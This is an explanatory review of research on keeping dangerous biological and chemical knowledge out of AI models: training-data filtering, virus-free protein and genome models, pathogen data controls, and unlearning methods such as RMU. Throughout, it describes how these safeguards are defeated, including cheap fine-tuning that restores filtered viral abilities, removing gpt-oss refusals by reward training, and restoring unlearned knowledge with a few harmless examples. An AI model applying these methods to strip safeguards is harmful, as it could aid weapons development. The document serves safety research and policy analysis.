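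Filtering training data is tamper-resistant only in comparison with earlier methods, since $50 of computing can undo it. It lasts more than ten times as long under attack as those methods, but they were extremely weak. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" and that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They reported how well the models resisted up to that point, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat it as roughly the point at which models recover the filtered knowledge. This difference barely affects the price of an attack, since a few thousand extra steps would add only a few dollars.

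The text may cost far more than the computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But that estimate assumes starting from nothing, and researchers can already apply for the WMDP documents, while much of dual-use biology is in published papers. Detailed instructions for a weapon would be much harder to find, though nobody knows how much more an attacker would gain from training on them than on ordinary papers.

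Leaving weapons knowledge out of a model's training protects against some attackers much more than others. Someone who can only chat with the model can't fine-tune it unless the developer offers that service. An amateur who downloads the weights has to collect the right papers and learn some machine learning to fine-tune it. A state with its own virologists could easily afford to do this.

Researchers are trying to make it harder to fine-tune a model on weapons knowledge. For example, *DETER* (2026) tests whether a developer can do this during pretraining with the material that a filter would throw away.

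### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch. They trained one model in each pair on the full mix of text and the other on an equal number of documents from the text that remained after a classifier had removed the harmful ones.

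Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers for filtering out weapons information on artificial documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. It was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94. Combining the two slightly increased the weapons knowledge of the language model trained on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. If so, a developer can't judge a filter by how well it sorts test documents, and has to train a language model on the filtered data to find out how well the filter works.

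The filter they chose reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. This looks tiny, but a model that knew nothing would still get 25 percent by guessing among four options. The unfiltered model was therefore only 8.7 points better than guessing, and filtering took away 2.9 of those points:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Both accuracies have a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the drop is probably real. The filtered model did no worse on general knowledge, prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. Mathematics results were noisier but showed no significant loss at the chosen setting.

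A one-third reduction is respectable for a filter that does so little harm to the model's other abilities. But two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained, and the unfiltered model had very little to start with. Chen and colleagues also didn't test how easily fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge, which they left for later work. The results on side effects are encouraging, but they are little evidence about whether a filter could make a strong model safe.

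### Filtering words inside documents

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must sometimes discard useful text or keep unwanted text. If an article about genetically modified crops contains two sentences on edible vaccines, a filter for medical content must either remove the whole article or keep those sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to train models with knowledge of biology but not of medicine.

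To decide which tokens were medical, Rathi and Radford applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics, to an existing Google model. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical topics. Neighbouring tokens needed to activate only one, so that the labels would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a classifier that needed less compute, and ran it over the training text. In some models they left the medical tokens visible but stopped the model from learning to predict them. In others they replaced each medical token with a blank, which worked better.

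The researchers' main measure is "compute slowdown," the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the estimated compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30.

The largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One of them answered a question about bone cysts by calling them "a type of bacteria." Performance fell slightly in biology and was unaffected in science subjects further from medicine.

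The slowdown doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing. Rathi and Radford measured that separately by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered one. At the largest size, a model with its medical tokens blanked out needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, an unlearning method. A model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Document filtering's advantage here is much smaller than *Deep Ignorance* reported, though the two studies used different subjects, comparison methods and criteria for recovery. The difference is a reason not to assume that filters in general make models "ten times more resistant".

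Lacking knowledge might also have made the models harder to control, since a model may need to recognise a dangerous subject to refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The models with blanked-out tokens learned this better than the unfiltered model, apparently because they could easily tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the models trained without medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

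Their most hopeful finding is that filtering had more effect on larger models. Unfiltered models get much better at medicine as they grow, but filtered models have little medical text to learn from, so the gap between them widens. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein models. If this trend continued in the largest systems, filtering would be one of the few safeguards that become more effective as AI becomes more capable.

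But 1.8 billion parameters is small, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that the filter misses, or from a handful of search results. GPT-2, an early language model, similarly learned some basic French from scraps of French in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford also found that small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the models then lost some of their other knowledge.

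### Why Anthropic relied on other safeguards

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering training data for chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering has an appeal other safeguards lack, because if a model really knew nothing useful, Anthropic wouldn't have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights.

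According to Wei, filtering out only the material directly about weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but he expected that successful filtering would remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists, and he wasn't sure the reduction in risk justified that loss. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with search and other tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of material too, and didn't find it reassuring enough. The company preferred safety classifiers, which it can update when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

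Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that he was glad to hear this but wanted more evidence. Wei hadn't said how much dangerous knowledge each filter removed, or how much ordinary science went with it. It wasn't clear whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or something more careful, whether its tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, or whether it had run all the experiments instead of extrapolating from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. His own team had found that replacing them with general biology prevented most of the damage. Models trained this way scored close to random on the weapons-related questions, with no notable loss on ordinary biology questions.

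He thought the conflict with science might be less severe than Wei suggested, because perhaps only a few scientists need the dangerous material. A developer could then give the filtered model to nearly everyone and train a specialist version for registered researchers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that if a developer filters from the start, it has to train two separate models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest systems. Under O'Brien's proposal, the developer avoids much of this expense by training one filtered model most of the way and then teaching a copy the missing subjects.

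O'Brien and Wei were partly talking about different problems. O'Brien's team wanted a small model to fail questions from memory, and it did. Anthropic needed a leading model with a search engine to give little help to someone making a weapon. That is a much higher standard, and the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supports Wei's view that filtering can't meet it alone. If Anthropic can reliably stop a model from finding and explaining dangerous papers, it may not need the filter, but it can do that only while the model runs on computers it controls. Wei's reasoning is therefore much weaker for open-weight models, as O'Brien pointed out, and it also leaves Anthropic exposed if somebody steals the weights.

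The value of filtering depends largely on whether it can remove most of the dangerous knowledge without removing most of biology too. Wei didn't describe the models or tests behind his answer, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. O'Brien's results are public but come from small models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unanswered whether dangerous skills can emerge from harmless text that passes a filter, and whether filtering one subject might damage a model's abilities in another. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

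Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, might have provided a practical test. A commenter on Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material out of the model's training data, hoping to keep it below the threshold for stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods" in its passage on training data, including the removal of duplicates and classification. The passage doesn't specify any subject that was filtered or how much data was removed.

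Anthropic filtered Opus 4's training data, but after testing the model it still couldn't rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. All the plans contained critical errors, but the result was close enough to the lower limit that Anthropic released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The participants could use Claude's research tools, so gaps in the model's knowledge would not necessarily have held them back. Anthropic published no comparison with an unfiltered Opus 4, so there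 is no way to tell how much the filtering achieved.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI couldn't rely on classifiers when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss* documentation reports that it filtered the training data for harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge," by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their usual share.

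Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with the larger model. They assumed the attacker had good machine-learning skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could fine-tune gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for answering unsafe requests, which brought the refusal rate close to zero without harming its other abilities. Then they trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and gave it specialist data. Because the model was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had another OpenAI model insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

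The fine-tuned model improved substantially, but it still fell short of human experts at correcting procedures. It generally did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well as o3 on tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's safety advisers also judged the fine-tuned gpt-oss to be below this level. The team also found that other open-weight models already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. An attacker could use those instead, so releasing gpt-oss would add little danger.

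This test was unusually serious. Most developers had measured only whether the released model refused bad requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain. OpenAI also sought outside advice on the method. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) that OpenAI had adopted five of the six most urgent recommendations and eight of 17 overall.

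But the study doesn't show that the filter made gpt-oss safe. To isolate the effect of training on less biology text, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. They removed o4-mini's refusals and expected it to do better at biology than gpt-oss, but it didn't. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins," but they also suggested that if extra biology text had done so little for o4-mini, an attacker might not gain much by adding it to gpt-oss.

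The comparison is weak evidence against filtering in general. OpenAI had halved some datasets, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed every document its filter caught. A model that reads about a technique in 50 papers instead of 100 will probably still learn it. OpenAI's result does support Wei's point that a light filter achieves little. The company justified releasing gpt-oss mainly by the model's limited abilities, even after fine-tuning, and by what people could already download. Neither reason would hold for a later open-weight model that was much better at biology than its rivals.

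### The same filters in a censor's hands

Governments can also use these methods to keep information from people, because a filter works the same way whether its keyword list covers viruses or massacres. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make AI models safer are unintentionally improving censorship tools.

Ball and Hackemann's main example is China. They cite 2024 reporting that Chinese AI companies remove problematic material from training data and build lists of forbidden keywords, including phrases connected with "inciting the subversion of state power." The state has also been preparing approved training text, such as a "mainstream values corpus" from the Communist Party's official newspaper. The effects can spread to companies that don't want to censor anything. Western models sometimes avoid sensitive subjects when prompted in simplified Chinese, which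 Ball and Hackemann attribute to censored text in the models' training data.

Filtering training data is harder for a censor than blocking a list of forbidden questions, because it requires control of the whole training process and a great deal of money. But it is also harder to get around. A user may be able to trick a model into discussing a subject it was trained to avoid, but no trick will make it recount an event that was missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues want this property in models that terrorists might obtain, but it is just as attractive to government censors.

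It is less clear how much safety research adds to this danger. The Chinese companies were using keyword lists before *Deep Ignorance* came out, and censors can think of such lists without biosecurity research. The newer classifiers are more worrying because they can recognise viewpoints that keywords would miss. Even so, filtering has the same weakness for a censor as for a biosecurity team. Someone who knows what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 can get the model to discuss it by pasting an account into the prompt. This doesn't help people who have never heard of the event and so don't think to ask about it, and they are the people a censor most wants to keep uninformed.

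Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but they call for competition among models and for audits, so that no single company or government decides what knowledge everyone's model contains. Audits would require developers to be more open than they have been. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what it had removed or how much. One researcher told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive," partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

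A collection of the removed documents would make a convenient reading list for an attacker, which is a good reason not to publish everything. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld that collection. A company could similarly publish the subjects it filters and the share of text it removes. Outsiders could then question the model on history and politics to check whether the company had removed anything else.

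## Biology models trained without virus data

O'Brien and colleagues had to guess which documents contained dangerous biology. Developers of models trained on genetic data have an easier job, because scientific databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. They can delete every sequence labelled as viral, along with anything that closely resembles one, so filtering should work at least as well for these models as for any others.

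### How a model learns from proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists can write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 common kinds. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings, predicting letters that the training software has hidden from the letters that remain. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns, such as which amino acids can replace each other without ruining the protein. Biohub's *ESM3* describes this method for a model of the same name, which also fills in missing parts of a protein's structure and function.

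Genome models do something similar with DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The model predicts the next letter in a sequence, much as ChatGPT completes a sentence (Stanford, 2025).

These models can predict which mutations are likely to be harmful without being trained on data about mutations' effects. Researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to the original and mutated sequences. Evolution removes most harmful changes, so a mutation to which the model assigns a very low probability is often damaging. Researchers can use Evo 2 this way to predict which changes to BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are likely to cause disease. Applied to a virus, the same method could help a vaccine designer prepare for new variants or help someone make the virus more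 dangerous.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open lost

Anyone can download Evo 2 or ESM3-open, the public version of ESM3, so their developers limited what the models learned. Evo 2's training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. ESM3-open's developers removed sequences unique to viruses and all sequences from organisms on the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also stopped the model from following prompts about viruses and toxins.

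Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that Evo 2 poorly predicted the genomes of viruses excluded from its training data. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. ScienceBlog reported that when testers tried to make it generate proteins of disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random."

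ESM3-open's developers ran a better test, because they also trained a matching model without the filter. They checked how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On viral proteins, the filter reduced the score from 0.28 to 0.17, which is about the score of a standard table of amino acid substitutions that contains no information about the particular protein. On other proteins, the score fell only from 0.46 to 0.45.

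ESM3-open still predicted the shapes of viral proteins almost as well as the unfiltered model, scoring 0.56 against 0.60. The filter presumably made so little difference because proteins fold according to the same physics in viruses and in cells. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open's internal representations also still separate viral proteins from cellular ones, which suggests that such models could help screen for viruses. So a developer who removes viruses from the training data may keep one of the defensive uses.

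More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biology models for biosecurity risks before release, but developers have done so for fewer than 2.5 percent of models, according to a count cited by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Evo 2 and ESM3 are among the models that were tested.

### The same model at five sizes

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues tested whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow, which two filtered models are too few to establish. They used the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model, and trained it from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each.

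They also varied how much the filter removed. The widest filter, tier 0, removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. Tier 1 removed only the viral proteins, tier 2 only those from viruses that infect eukaryotes, and tier 3 only those from viruses that infect humans. They used two narrower groups, viral pathogens of concern and influenza A, only for testing. Each group is a subset of the one before it. Tier 0 covers 4.8 percent of the training entries, and tier 3 covers 0.11 percent.

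The team gave the models three tests:

- **Hidden letters.** The model predicts missing amino acids in proteins it has never seen.
- **Mutation effects.** The researchers compare the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins.
- **Contacts.** A simple statistical program uses the model's internal data to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

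Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins. It clearly worsened mutation predictions only in the two largest models, lowering the agreement score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion. The precision of contact predictions fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion. Results for non-viral proteins hardly changed, except that the largest models became slightly better at predicting contacts.

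As with Rathi and Radford's language models, the filtered models improved on the excluded subject as they grew, but much more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Between the smallest size and the largest, the unfiltered model's score for viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the model trained without viral proteins gained 0.071:

0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36%

On non-viral proteins, the filtered model achieved 99 percent of the unfiltered model's improvement, which is close to what a developer would want from a filter. But Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

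In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the measured decline in the ability to predict hidden letters. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse. For the influenza family, the mutation score fell by only 0.018.

ESM-2 is rather poor at viruses compared with other protein models, which weakens the main result a good deal. The unfiltered versions were best at retroviruses, so a filter had the most to remove there. A model that was good at influenza might lose much more from filtering, but the experiment can't show whether it would. The tests also measured skill at predicting viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how much a given loss of that skill reduces the danger.

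Widening the filter had a modest effect. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many entries as tier 3 but caused only about 1.6 times as much loss in predicting viral letters. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. A developer can therefore target particular families and keep most of the model's skill with others. For the same reason, the model probably keeps its skill with any family that the developer forgets to remove.

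### Less than $80 to undo

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they did as well as unfiltered models of the same size. The most expensive case was predicting hidden letters with a 3-billion-parameter model, which took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), or 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At $4 an hour, that costs $47 to $79.

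| Model size (parameters) | Computing needed, in exaFLOPs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with what they regained. The researchers also trained a restored model and an unfiltered one further on laboratory data about mutations. The two ended up almost equally good, so the filter no longer had a practical effect.

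The compute a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one rises with model size for two reasons. A larger model needs more calculations for each amino acid it processes, about four times as many at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. It also has a wider gap to close, because an unfiltered model of the same size performs much better on viruses. The team had expected larger models to need less data, since they learn faster from each example. They do learn faster, but not by enough to make up for the wider gap.

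Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, and for an amateur it might. Going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, a 4.6-fold increase, multiplied the cost by three to six. If costs kept rising at that rate, restoring a model a hundred times larger would take roughly $1,000 to $16,000 of computing. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a few training runs, but it would have to be far too low for the price to matter to a state or a well-funded group.

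Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite trend. The share of the original training needed for recovery fell as their language models grew, but rose as the protein models grew. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount of data. Suppose a model ten times larger needs twice as much data to recover. If its original training also used ten times as much data, the share falls to a fifth of what it was, but if the original training used the same amount, the share doubles. The difference in subject may also contribute. An attacker's cost depends on the total computing needed, whatever share of the original training that is.

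### Fine-tuning Evo 2

Evo 2, a model that people actually use, has the same weakness. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned its smaller version on the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The model became much better at predicting those genomes. It also improved somewhat on viruses it hadn't seen, but not significantly more than a comparison version fine-tuned on bacteriophages.

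The fine-tuned model could also predict, slightly better than chance, which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus escape the immune system. An existing tool built for that purpose did far better. The team didn't test whether the model could design viral sequences. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that models can sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly.

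Since a better tool is already public, a fine-tuned Evo 2 probably adds little danger today. For the same reason, leaving viruses out of Evo 2 achieved less than it seems to. Black and colleagues note that limiting what genome models can do with viruses may also hold back vaccine design, where speed matters most during an epidemic.

Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle to fine-tuning such a model. Righetti and colleagues report that an AI engineer with no background in biology largely repeated the Evo 2 result in a weekend with the help of a coding agent. An outsider with the weights therefore needs the missing data, a modest budget, and less and less expertise.

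### Restricting the data itself

Most of the data in these experiments was already public, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing it out of their estimate. Deleting virus sequences from one model's training data does little when anyone can download the same sequences and train the model on them. If only a few laboratories had the data, the $80 of computing would be useless to anyone else.

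Data can cost much more than computing. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, cost around $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The archive of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. Three graduate students at MIT later took four months to build a model as accurate as AlphaFold 2's successor. When a small team can build a dangerous model from public data, a developer's decision not to build it offers little protection.

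*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The level depends on how much a type of data is expected to help a model gain a dangerous capability, and the restrictions become stricter as the risk rises. Researchers would have to prove who they are and get approval for their intended use of especially worrying new datasets. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, also argues for controls and cites an appeal by more than 100 researchers to prevent misuse of AI in biology.

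This rule would be a collection limit for AI developers without approval and a use limit for approved laboratories. A scientist at an approved laboratory could still copy the files or train a forbidden model with them, just as FBI staff with valid logins could run improper searches. The rule would also do little against a state that can infect cells and measure the results in its own laboratories. It would mainly stop people who can afford computing but cannot produce the data.

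Controls on new data can keep it out of every model trained outside a secure laboratory, including those whose developers don't care about biosecurity, whereas filtering protects only one model. Once someone posts the data publicly, other people will have copies that a later restriction can't retrieve. The proposals therefore focus heavily on data that scientists have yet to create.

The experiments on protein models partly support this approach. Models became good at predicting a virus family's proteins mainly by training on that family, so withholding data on a few dangerous families might work without restricting data on the rest. But it wouldn't work completely, because a filtered model can regain some of the lost ability from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned one on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed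 63 percent of the original gap between the filtered and unfiltered models in predicting viral mutations, though only 33 percent on a separate set of viral experiments. Righetti and colleagues add that AI agents could assemble new datasets from results scattered through published papers.

A related proposal would restrict the use of finished tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends setting access to each tool according to its risk and checking that users are legitimate. Developers could also monitor how people use their tools, but developers of the riskiest ones would have to stop releasing the weights.

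### The case for open data

Biologists have good reasons to dislike restrictions on data. Evo 2's developers released its weights, code and training data to speed up research. AlphaFold exists because thousands of scientists put their protein structures in a public archive, and few of them could have predicted that use. A committee deciding who may use a dataset would tend to approve the uses it already understands. Established universities would also get approval more easily than small laboratories or independent researchers.

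Jaspreet Pannu, one of the researchers behind the data levels, says legitimate researchers should have access. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), she objects to posting such data anonymously online "where no one can track who downloads it." Tracking downloads requires accounts and identity checks, and somebody has to decide who counts as legitimate.

The hardest case is a new epidemic. A post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the proposals but asks how they would have worked early in the outbreak. Scientists needed data about an unfamiliar human virus immediately, and a system built to protect dangerous viral data might well have restricted it. Regulators could write an emergency exemption, but everything released under it would stay public after the emergency, including data that might help a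 model with related viruses. An exemption could still be the right choice, since delaying a vaccine would certainly cause harm and the later misuse might never happen.

Nobody has settled which data belongs in the restricted levels. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on this, so some make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but are uncertain whether harmful capabilities require new data. If public data is enough, the controls would burden scientists without stopping anyone. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, argues in *Build biological data access controls* that restricting a narrow category of data could gain meaningful time, but says nobody is doing the experiments to confirm this or building the institutions to carry it out. The protein study provides some of this evidence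 for predicting proteins, but not for designing a working virus.

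## Unlearning and removable modules

Filtering training data can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Unlearning is meant to do this by changing the model's weights, at far less cost than training a new model. But most unlearning methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. Some researchers have therefore begun to train models that keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part, which the developer can delete before release.

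### The WMDP test

AI companies used to test for dangerous knowledge mostly in private, so outside researchers had no common way to check whether an unlearning method worked. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that anyone could use, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. O'Brien's team later used the biology questions for *Deep Ignorance*.

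A biology question might cover published research on making known viruses more transmissible, which someone would need to understand before designing a new one. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private check. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems to be a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

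Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge. That reasoning makes sense for a model that never learned the subject, but a model can also score badly because something stops it from using what it knows, and a multiple-choice test can't distinguish the two cases.

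### How RMU works

The same project produced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, for the next layer to use. RMU fine-tunes the model so that the activations at one chosen layer become useless on dangerous text and stay the same on other text. The training software tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

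L = (average over dangerous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²) + α × (average over other text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²)

Here h(t) is the model's activations for token t, and h₀(t) is what they were before unlearning. The vector u has length 1 and points in a random direction, which the developer picks once by drawing a random number for each element (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). The number c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how much the second part counts. The first part is smallest when every dangerous token produces the same meaningless activations, c·u, and the second is smallest when other tokens produce the same activations as before unlearning.

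In benchmark tests, the unlearning method RMU appeared to remove most hazardous biology knowledge with little loss of general ability. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The RMU version answered 29.9 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 64.4 percent for the original model and 25 percent for guessing. On MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

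Li and colleagues had also tried to break an early version of the method, which pushed activations towards those of a "novice" instead of in a random direction. They used a program that searches automatically for jailbreaks. It got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but after more than seven hours it had got only gibberish from the unlearned one. The test used only one question from biology and one from cybersecurity. The team also trained simple programs to read the right answers out of the model's activations, but these did little better than guessing. They concluded that the method did more than superficially hide the knowledge. Its main drawback was that the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which many people want to learn for harmless reasons.

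But RMU's objective rewards scrambled activations at one layer, not the loss of any fact. In the early version, training changed only that layer and the two before it. The easiest way for the model to satisfy this objective is probably to recognise a dangerous subject and add noise, leaving the facts intact in the rest of the weights. If so, anything that stops the noise should bring the facts back at once.

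### How quickly the knowledge returns

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on just ten examples of the harmless text that unlearning was supposed to preserve. The examples didn't contain the dangerous knowledge, so the model couldn't have learned it from them. Its accuracy on the biology questions still recovered most of the way:

(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5 ≈ 92%

They did the same to a model treated with NPO, another unlearning method, and to another model they had trained to refuse questions on these subjects.

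| Treatment | Biology accuracy after treatment | After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | Not applicable |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

RMU was slightly less robust than refusal training, which doesn't try to remove knowledge, though refusal training lowered the model's general score more. Another attack raised the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7 percent, slightly above the original model's, without changing any of the weights, so the knowledge must still have been in them.

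RMU's designers intended it for companies that keep their weights private, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that the RMU team had already found that fine-tuning on the dangerous text undoes it. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmless text also undoes it.

When an attacker does fine-tune on dangerous text, it's harder to tell whether the fine-tuning uncovered facts that were still in the model or taught them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate these explanations. They used sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of various 20th-century events. They made the model unlearn all of the facts, fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model gets those right, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

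They also gave a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has really removed the date, the model's weights should look no different in that imaginary world. In symbols, the unlearning process U must satisfy

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, Y is the fact, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

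None of the three methods they tested on Llama 3 8B, including RMU, came close. After fine-tuning on 628 facts, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning. This figure flatters the attack a little, because it includes lucky guesses. For a model that originally got 60 percent on a four-option test, 88 percent of that is 52.8, and the share of real knowledge recovered is

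(52.8 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 27.8 / 35 ≈ 79%

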